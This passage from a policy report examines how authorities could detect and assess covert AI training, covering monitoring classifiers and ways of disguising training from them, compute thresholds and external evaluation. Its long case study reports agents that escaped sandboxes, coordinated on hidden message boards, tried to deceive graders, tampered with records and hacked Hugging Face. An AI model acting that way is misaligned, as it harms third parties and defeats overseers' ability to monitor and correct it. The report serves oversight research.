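More fundamentally, all the power traces were simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part themselves, and data centre companies keep power recordings of whole facilities private. The detection rates are therefore predictions about real sites. The simulations also left out reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time running the AI model to produce answers. This is an important gap because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement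 learning for new capabilities.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on real hardware, covering nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. The readings contain no weights or training data, so an operator gives away little by sharing them.

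Rahman and Tajdari then alternated for five rounds between devising disguises and improving the classifier. In the last round, they used knowledge of the classifier's inner workings to design disguises against it. The improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of this disguised training when the disguise was new to it, and all of it after learning from examples of the disguise.

A cheating operator would presumably choose a disguise the regulator had never seen, so the lower figures matter most. But the hardest cases involved a single chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, because the traffic between chips gave it more evidence. That is encouraging, since frontier training needs thousands of chips, although these tests used at most eight.

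All these results assume that nobody falsifies the readings. Software on the machine collects them, and an operator who controls that software could invent values or replay old ones. The assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider is checking a customer, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. Cloud providers could therefore use this method well before an inspector could rely on it to check the owner of a data centre.

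An inspector can avoid the problem by bringing a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models that were not in their classifier's training data. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

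Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. For three of them, their classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised training without having seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the AI model, and at least 98% after they added a rule to detect weight updates. This reliability requires physical access. Inspectors would probably have to monitor the probes on site continuously, and covering every chip at the 100,000-chip site would take 100,000 probes.

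Both classifiers learned from examples of training. A monitor can instead learn from the operator's declared work alone and raise an alarm at anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

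The false-alarm figure is less impressive than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of those hours. There were no false alarms during inference, but the recording was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Kimpson also found that a monitor that learned from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely, because if training were accidentally included, the monitor would treat it as normal and raise no alarm. They would also need to run some training of their own from time to time to check that the monitor still detected it. Because the monitor reacts to any undeclared work, an alarm does not show that the work was training.

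### How many alarms would be false

A low false-alarm rate can still produce a lot of false alarms when innocent sites vastly outnumber guilty ones. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If an inspector treated each window separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, one innocent site would produce

288 × 0.01 = 2.88,

or about three false alarms a day. A thousand sites would produce nearly 2,900, far more than any inspectorate could investigate.

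The method that combines a day's evidence does much better. Suppose it watches 1,000 sites for a day and one of them is hiding a training run. It has an 87% chance of flagging the guilty site, so the expected number of correct alarms is 0.87. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms from the other 999 sites is about 1. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

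0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

The answer depends heavily on how common cheating is and on the real false-alarm rate.

| Guilty sites among 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Expected correct alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.87 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.87 | 1.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.87 | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.7 | 1.0 | 90% |

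Kimpson and colleagues measured the 0.15% false-alarm rate in the second row from three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. With so few alarms, they could not exclude a true rate of 0.44%. The rate could be much higher at a real site that regularly did training-like work, since that work might set off the alarm every day.

An alarm therefore justifies an inspection but not a shutdown. Closing a data centre over a false alarm could interrupt a service that millions of people use, while an inspection would cause comparatively little disruption. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

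A second test can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose inspectors visit the flagged site and apply a classifier that catches only 43% of disguised training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. Rahman and Tajdari report these rates, the first for their hardest disguise. If this test is also positive, the chance that the site is training a model rises from 47% to about 92%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but an unusually regular workload that isn't training could mislead both.

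If a site triggers no alarm, the chance that it is cheating falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,700. But that would be little reassurance if the one site that escaped detection was training a superintelligence.

### Repeating part of the training

If the operator declares a training run, the inspector can check it more directly by repeating part of it and seeing whether the result matches. Scher and Thiergart include this among their methods and cite a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

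First, the operator gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint from the run, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The inspector then picks a stretch between two checkpoints at random. The operator hands over the earlier checkpoint and the data, code and settings for that stretch, and the inspector runs the same steps on separate computers. If the operator's declaration is true, the inspector should get the later checkpoint. The match may not be exact, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round the results slightly differently, so the two sides have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

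The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the operator of the 29-day run saved a checkpoint every ten minutes and lied about what happened in 5% of the stretches. If the inspector checked 50 stretches at random, the chance of finding at least one lie would be

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Those 50 stretches make up about 1.2% of the run. Repeating them on 10,000 chips working at the same efficiency would take about three and a half days.

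A successful check is good evidence that the declared data and code produced the model. It also lets an inspector confirm the size of the run, which matters if the law sets a compute threshold, and identify which model any later safety tests should examine. But an operator might supply data or code designed to pass the check while hiding something, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Inspectors can check declared inference similarly, by rerunning a sample of the questions on the same model and comparing the answers.

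The drawback is that the inspector has to handle a developer's most valuable secrets. A thief could take the checkpoint and also the data and code, which would help a rival build its own model. The check could create the risk of theft that early intervention is meant to reduce.

The usual answer is to do the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. A domestic regulator might build one with the developer's help. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival states, since each would suspect the other of tampering with the building or the chips.

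### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Even if every declared job is genuine, the chips may also have done undeclared work. The inspector therefore has to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total with power meters, because every calculation uses energy.

Energy use is a poor measure of computation, because the same amount of energy can power very different numbers of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an Nvidia A100 chip used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the format of the numbers and their values. Even within a single format, it varied twofold.

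Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation an inspector with a power meter could not rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure comes from a demonstration in which a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run might have used. The upper figure is a theoretical limit, and it can exceed 1 because chips handle some number formats faster than others.

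The limit falls to 0.34 if the inspector also repeats the declared work and measures its energy use. But if the inspector doesn't know how fast the chip's clock was running, the limit stays near 1, and there is no deployable way to find out the clock speed yet. With several further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, the limit falls to 0.059.

Even 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden work at a large site. The measurements cover single chips, but if the same fraction applied to all 100,000 H100s in the example, the meter could not rule out about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of hidden work a day. At that rate, an operator could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in two days, although reaching 10^26 would take more than six months. Energy accounting might eventually limit secret frontier training, but it is too imprecise to enforce a low threshold at a very large site.

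### Monitoring hardware that resists tampering

Better accounting probably requires a trustworthy record from the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari write that their method would need a monitor that takes its readings from a part of the chip the operator can't alter. The chip would have to sign those readings with a secret key so that nobody can substitute old data, and the machine would have to check at start-up that the monitoring software is genuine.

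Some AI chips already have related security features, and Baker and colleagues think these could eventually log a chip's activity in enough detail to verify what it did. But the chip's supplier might not be trustworthy, and owners might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. It may therefore be easier to attach separate devices to existing chips. One kind would intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Another, a secure processor, would compare a chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched, so the inspector would never see the weights. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

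In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant readings and monitoring software that such schemes depend on did not yet exist. The same hardware might also let someone switch chips off remotely, which is one reason Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

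A simpler option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers questions, because sending text requires little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site but not see any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes to existing technology. The protection would weaken as developers found ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit, and eventually the limit might interfere with ordinary use of models.

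## Can anyone tell during training that a system will be dangerous?

Once inspectors have confirmed that a site is training a model, someone has to judge whether the model will be dangerous. Early in the run there is little to examine, because the abilities that worry governments haven't appeared yet. An authority can act on the size of the run, which the developer knows before training starts, or it can test the unfinished model for signs of danger. Size is much easier to establish, but it is a crude guide to danger. Tests can reveal a specific threat, although perhaps too late, and a capable model may be able to distort the results.

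### Why regulators count operations

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mainly because regulators can apply them without understanding the model. A developer has to decide in advance how many chips to reserve and for how long, so it can tell a regulator roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. An inspector can then check that figure against the site's equipment and records. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models.

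If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example would violate it on its third day, and nobody would have to prove that the model could do anything harmful.

Scher and Thiergart say the size of pre-training is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. They suggest that governments might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use size instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out such a rule in detail. A size limit would apply to a huge but harmless model that only predicts the weather, and could miss a small but dangerous one that specialises in finding security flaws.

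### How a threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. They improve the training algorithm, choose better data or train on the outputs of a stronger model. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

Published estimates of r range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies four values in that range to an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The last column assumes, as before, that chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

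| Yearly reduction factor | Time for a hundredfold fall | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 hours |

The estimates differ partly because some researchers track how efficiently models learn to predict text, while others look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a test. The second approach probably gives faster rates, because the cheapest model often comes from a developer that is catching up and can learn from the leaders' methods and outputs. The slower rates may better indicate how soon an ability will first appear, and the faster ones how soon many others can copy it.

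Either way, a site as small as the one in the last column would be hard to find by satellite. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut covers more developers who pose no danger. They would also have to act quickly, because if the computation needed fell sixteenfold a year, a threshold they reviewed every two years would be 256 times too high by the next review.

A threshold on large runs can also miss gains from post-training and extra inference. Extra inference helps especially on tasks where it is easy to check whether an attempt worked, such as breaking into a computer. Suppose a model succeeds at such a task in 2% of attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

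1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The weights haven't changed, and neither has the training total that a threshold measures.

### Testing unfinished models

To test a model during training, evaluators load a checkpoint, connect it to tools and give it tasks that resemble the harm they fear. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks. In each one, the model has to turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Developers usually run such tests without the filters that customers would face, to find out the most the model can do.

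OpenAI has let outside organisations test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these organisations examined its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer networks.

A test during training measures the model as it is at that point, and later training may change it. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 runs, a tester who watches 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A developer that runs the model a million times during training would produce about 100 examples, but someone would still have to find them among the million runs.

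When a model cheats on tests, its scores are harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails, so lack of access was not the main difficulty.

### Forecasting from smaller models

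A forecast would give an authority more time to act than a test. To make one, developers train a series of small models, plot how their errors fall as computation rises, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI described using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict the finished model's error at guessing text. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems well, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

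Dangerous abilities are likely to seem to appear suddenly during training, because they often require many steps to go right. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the whole attack in about one of every 1,000 attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the attack 35% of the time. Someone who tested only complete attacks would see almost no successes at first, and then a serious threat. Testing each step separately gives an earlier warning, if the testers have guessed which steps an attacker would use.

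Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research are weaker still. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on this danger and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately.

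### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a model behaving roughly the same in tests as in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Developers have since released much more capable models, which are probably better at recognizing tests.

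A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. It might also study the test to defeat it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a model becoming dangerous before release. OpenAI ran its agents, each a separate copy of a model, in sandboxes. These are isolated environments with little or no internet access. The agents could install software through an internal store called Artifactory, which many of them shared.

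The trouble began during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet on 8 May using online files that it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, a file store, and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. Others soon found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

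A month later, agents taking the ExploitGym test gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory and used it so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the damaged system offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

The next day, it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, partly during the weeks when the first message board existed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent started a new board by creating folders in Artifactory and using their names as messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

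Most of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, which make up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without carrying out the attacks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Teams tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, alter their own records and tamper with the grading.

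As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

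OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects what a developer should guard against, because locking away the solutions would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer.

### Who noticed, and when

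OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before Hugging Face did.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
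| 5 July | After the crash, staff found that somebody had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI investigated and stopped the active tests |
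| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked for credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not about the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these agents came from a different internal model and had regained administrator access with key material that the earlier agents had left behind.

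About 55 days passed between the first sighting in May and the attribution in July, nearly twice the length of the 29-day training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board, even though other staff had seen it.

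### What the training records contained

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of records from past training and testing. Cheating had become more common over time in the training runs for the internal model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common in one of those runs. Unauthorised messages between agents were about as common at the end of that run as at the start, but their content became more serious. In some cases the training program had rewarded this conduct because the agent completed its task.

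That is good evidence that warning signs can appear during training, but it does not show that OpenAI could have recognised them reliably at the time. The reviewers knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI says that hindsight improved their search. It also says that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts. To judge how useful these signs are, an authority would need to know how often they appear in models that never attack anybody, and OpenAI does not give that figure.

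A compute threshold would not have singled out the internal model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was already on sale. The internal model's behavior depended heavily on how it was run. Agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A tester who examined the model only in that setup could easily have judged it safe.

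Testing agents one at a time might also have missed the danger, since METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

The outside investigation has important limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents to read them, though these were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent being studied had successfully disguised some of its commands. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its monitors saw.

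Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but says nearly everything it read came from the later period. Either way, the investigation did not cover the May training incidents, so the claim that the behaviour grew during training rests on OpenAI's own account.

### How OpenAI decided about its next models

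On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cyber rating in its safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later, with restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities.

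OpenAI was stricter with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company dropped a release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

Both decisions show that a developer can act on a test result before anyone outside the company is harmed. With Astra, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out a danger, even though it hadn't confirmed one. But Astra and its successor already existed by then, so the decisions controlled how people could use them, not whether OpenAI would create them. OpenAI also wrote the rules, ran the internal tests and chose the response.

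### Who outside a company can see the evidence

Until recently, outsiders often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier. It adds that the danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. The missed warnings at OpenAI support this, since testing the model would not have revealed what the on-call staff would decide on 27 June.

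In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the promise but warned that it might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

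METR is more independent, and its evaluators are already at work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the six team members have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

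Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from an early assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred, but a regulator reading the public version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

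OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including checkpoints, training records and reports from its monitors. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against it. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

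By late November 2026, some outsiders could see evidence from training that had previously stayed inside the companies. But they were there by invitation and worked for private organisations with no power to order a halt. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused it, could take weeks or months. The example run would probably be over by then.

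### How much evidence to demand

Because tests are unreliable, some people would cap training computation well below the level where they expect danger. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, about a sixty-sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The limit is meant to be conservative, but the margin would shrink as training became more efficient. If the computation needed to match GPT-5 fell threefold a year, a developer could match it within the limit after nearly four years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, that would take about one year.

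Such a limit would forbid new models of a kind that millions of people already use, even though most of those models have done nothing like what OpenAI's agents did. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to interfere only with work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage the company to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They are not certain that even this policy would do more good than harm, since governments might apply it badly or use it to favor a few companies.

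Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, doubts there is time to wait for better evidence. In a series of lectures, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the evidence that cautious regulators are waiting for could become harder to find as models improve. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if they build as fast as they can, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion.

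The Hugging Face incident offers evidence for both sides. Specific evidence of misconduct appeared weeks before the attack, which suggests that an authority need not always rely on size. But people at OpenAI had that evidence and didn't stop. A rule fixed in advance might have helped, such as one requiring a halt whenever agents reached the internet without permission. That rule would have applied in May, without anyone having to predict what the agents might do next. But someone has to think of the right rule beforehand, and unauthorised internet access may be common enough in ordinary training that this one would cause frequent halts.

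A size limit doesn't depend on such foresight, and a model can't evade it by behaving well during a test. It is most defensible where the feared harm is irreversible and no one can examine the training closely. Where evaluators have access, size may be more useful for deciding which runs to examine first. METR's agreement with OpenAI already starts with the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was no larger than one already on the market, so examining only the largest runs could miss a similar model.

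## How much can existing AI tools help the authorities?

Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had records of their earlier misconduct, but these were among far more records than its staff could read. AI models can read text at that scale, so one hopeful argument is that authorities could use existing AI to watch for anyone making something more dangerous.

OpenAI's later review covered millions of records of agents' work. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work, to read a million of them. Many copies of an AI model working in parallel could finish in days.

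Similar proposals long predate today's AI models. A 2007 talk on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, called on governments and security companies to build detectors for threatening machine minds, modelled on the networks that respond to computer viruses.

Supporters of AI-assisted policing add that an AI system should be easier to investigate than a human suspect, because developers can make it more transparent and it has fewer rights against a search. They also argue that police can use AI to develop new search methods if criminals use it to find new hiding places. But this assumes that the police's AI follows their instructions. If nobody knows how to make capable models do that reliably, the police's AI may have the same defect as the AI it is meant to catch.

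### The AI nanny

The most ambitious version is the "AI nanny", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work. Its design would discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

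Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that people will become less able to monitor them. He doesn't want a permanent ban on new technology, so he suggests a temporary guardian, which he thinks would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps improving itself and stays friendly.

According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems involved in making any superintelligence friendly. Goertzel answers a similar objection by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and that a nanny AI would not rewrite itself.

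Events in July 2026 weaken this answer, because OpenAI's agents did things that OpenAI never intended even though they had not redesigned themselves. Goertzel also had in mind a system whose designers write down its goals explicitly, whereas today's developers can only train a model and then test how it behaves. And a system that far above humans would be a superintelligence, so an authority trying to prevent superintelligence would have to build one first.

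Another proposal would build the nanny from narrow AI, systems that are good only at limited tasks such as linking database records or planning strategy. The most likely builder would be the intelligence agency of a nuclear power, which has the money, data and secrecy. It would use these systems to gain a decisive advantage over other states, then watch the whole world for unauthorised AI research. This plan would not need a superintelligence, but it requires one state to dominate all the others. That state could start a world war if it overestimated its lead, and even if it succeeded, the resulting government might be impossible to remove.

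### Searching images and trade records

Authorities can use AI for much more modest tasks. Intelligence agencies already run image-recognition software on satellite images for military purposes. Using this software to find hidden AI data centres is closer to a proposal than a tested method, because the searches described earlier relied on analysts who compared images with permits and company documents.

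Software could reduce the number of places those analysts have to look. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, analysts would have about 1,000 false alarms to rule out, which a national agency could manage. But the program might miss the one building that mattered, especially if its owner had disguised the cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements that are less robust than their six main methods of verification.

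AI could help with trade records in a similar way. Banks already use software to flag suspicious payments, and the Ukrainian procurement search mentioned earlier applied such methods to computing capacity on a small scale. A language model could go further by matching company names across languages, or by connecting a chip order with a planning application and a new substation. This would be particularly useful for locating chips whose owner is already known. It wouldn't help much with smuggled chips or a classified programme, because the records it needs may not exist.

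### Reading logs and code

Developers already use AI to read training and testing logs. OpenAI's review found a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The training program rewarded it. A person who saw only the finished post would have thought the agent had done its job.

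Such records are useful only if somebody reads them in time. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. The earliest incidents had happened in April.

Having AI read a developer's training code on a regulator's behalf is still a proposal. Because the code exists before the run begins, the AI could check in advance how large a run the developer plans and which behaviours the training will reward. But much the same code can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data and the number of chips. The AI could therefore expose a false declaration about the run more easily than predict what the model will be able to do.

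### Running evaluations

AI also runs some of the tests. Anthropic has published a tool called Petri, in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Anyone, including a government, can use it to try many more situations than human testers could set up. But Anthropic describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Anthropic's experience supports this caution. Its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the incidents it later found. It has since added tests aimed at those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its permissions. Such tests would probably catch a repeat of the same problem, but it is less clear that they would catch a new one.

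Government testers can find misconduct too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards.

That arrangement was cooperative, but Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current evaluations to enforce an international agreement, because these evaluations can't measure what a model is inclined to do and developers are likely to corrupt them. Automation makes evaluations cheaper but doesn't remove either problem.

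### An inspector that reports only a verdict

An AI inspector is a proposed way to check a developer's weights and code without exposing them to theft. The developer and the authority would agree on a question, such as whether a training run broke a particular rule. They would then load the developer's confidential material onto a sealed computer, along with an AI model that both had examined. The AI would read the material and report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and the two sides would erase the computer afterward.

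This protects secrets because a yes-or-no verdict contains so little information, just one bit. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain 16 trillion bits. But a series of verdicts could reveal a small secret, such as an important setting in the training code. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one value from

2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities.

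The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how many the authority could ask.

It would be harder to make sure the AI read the material correctly. A dishonest developer could fill its code with misleading comments, or hide instructions in the data telling the AI inspector to approve it. OpenAI's agents tried something similar in July, when they wrote output meant to mislead the automated graders. Each side might also fear that the other had secretly trained the inspector to overlook something. They could first test it on examples with known answers, but this might not reveal a carefully hidden flaw.

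Even an AI tool that read code and data perfectly could judge only the material it received. The authority would still have to check that the chips had used that same code and data, for example by repeating part of the training. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually run such confidential checks, but caution that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

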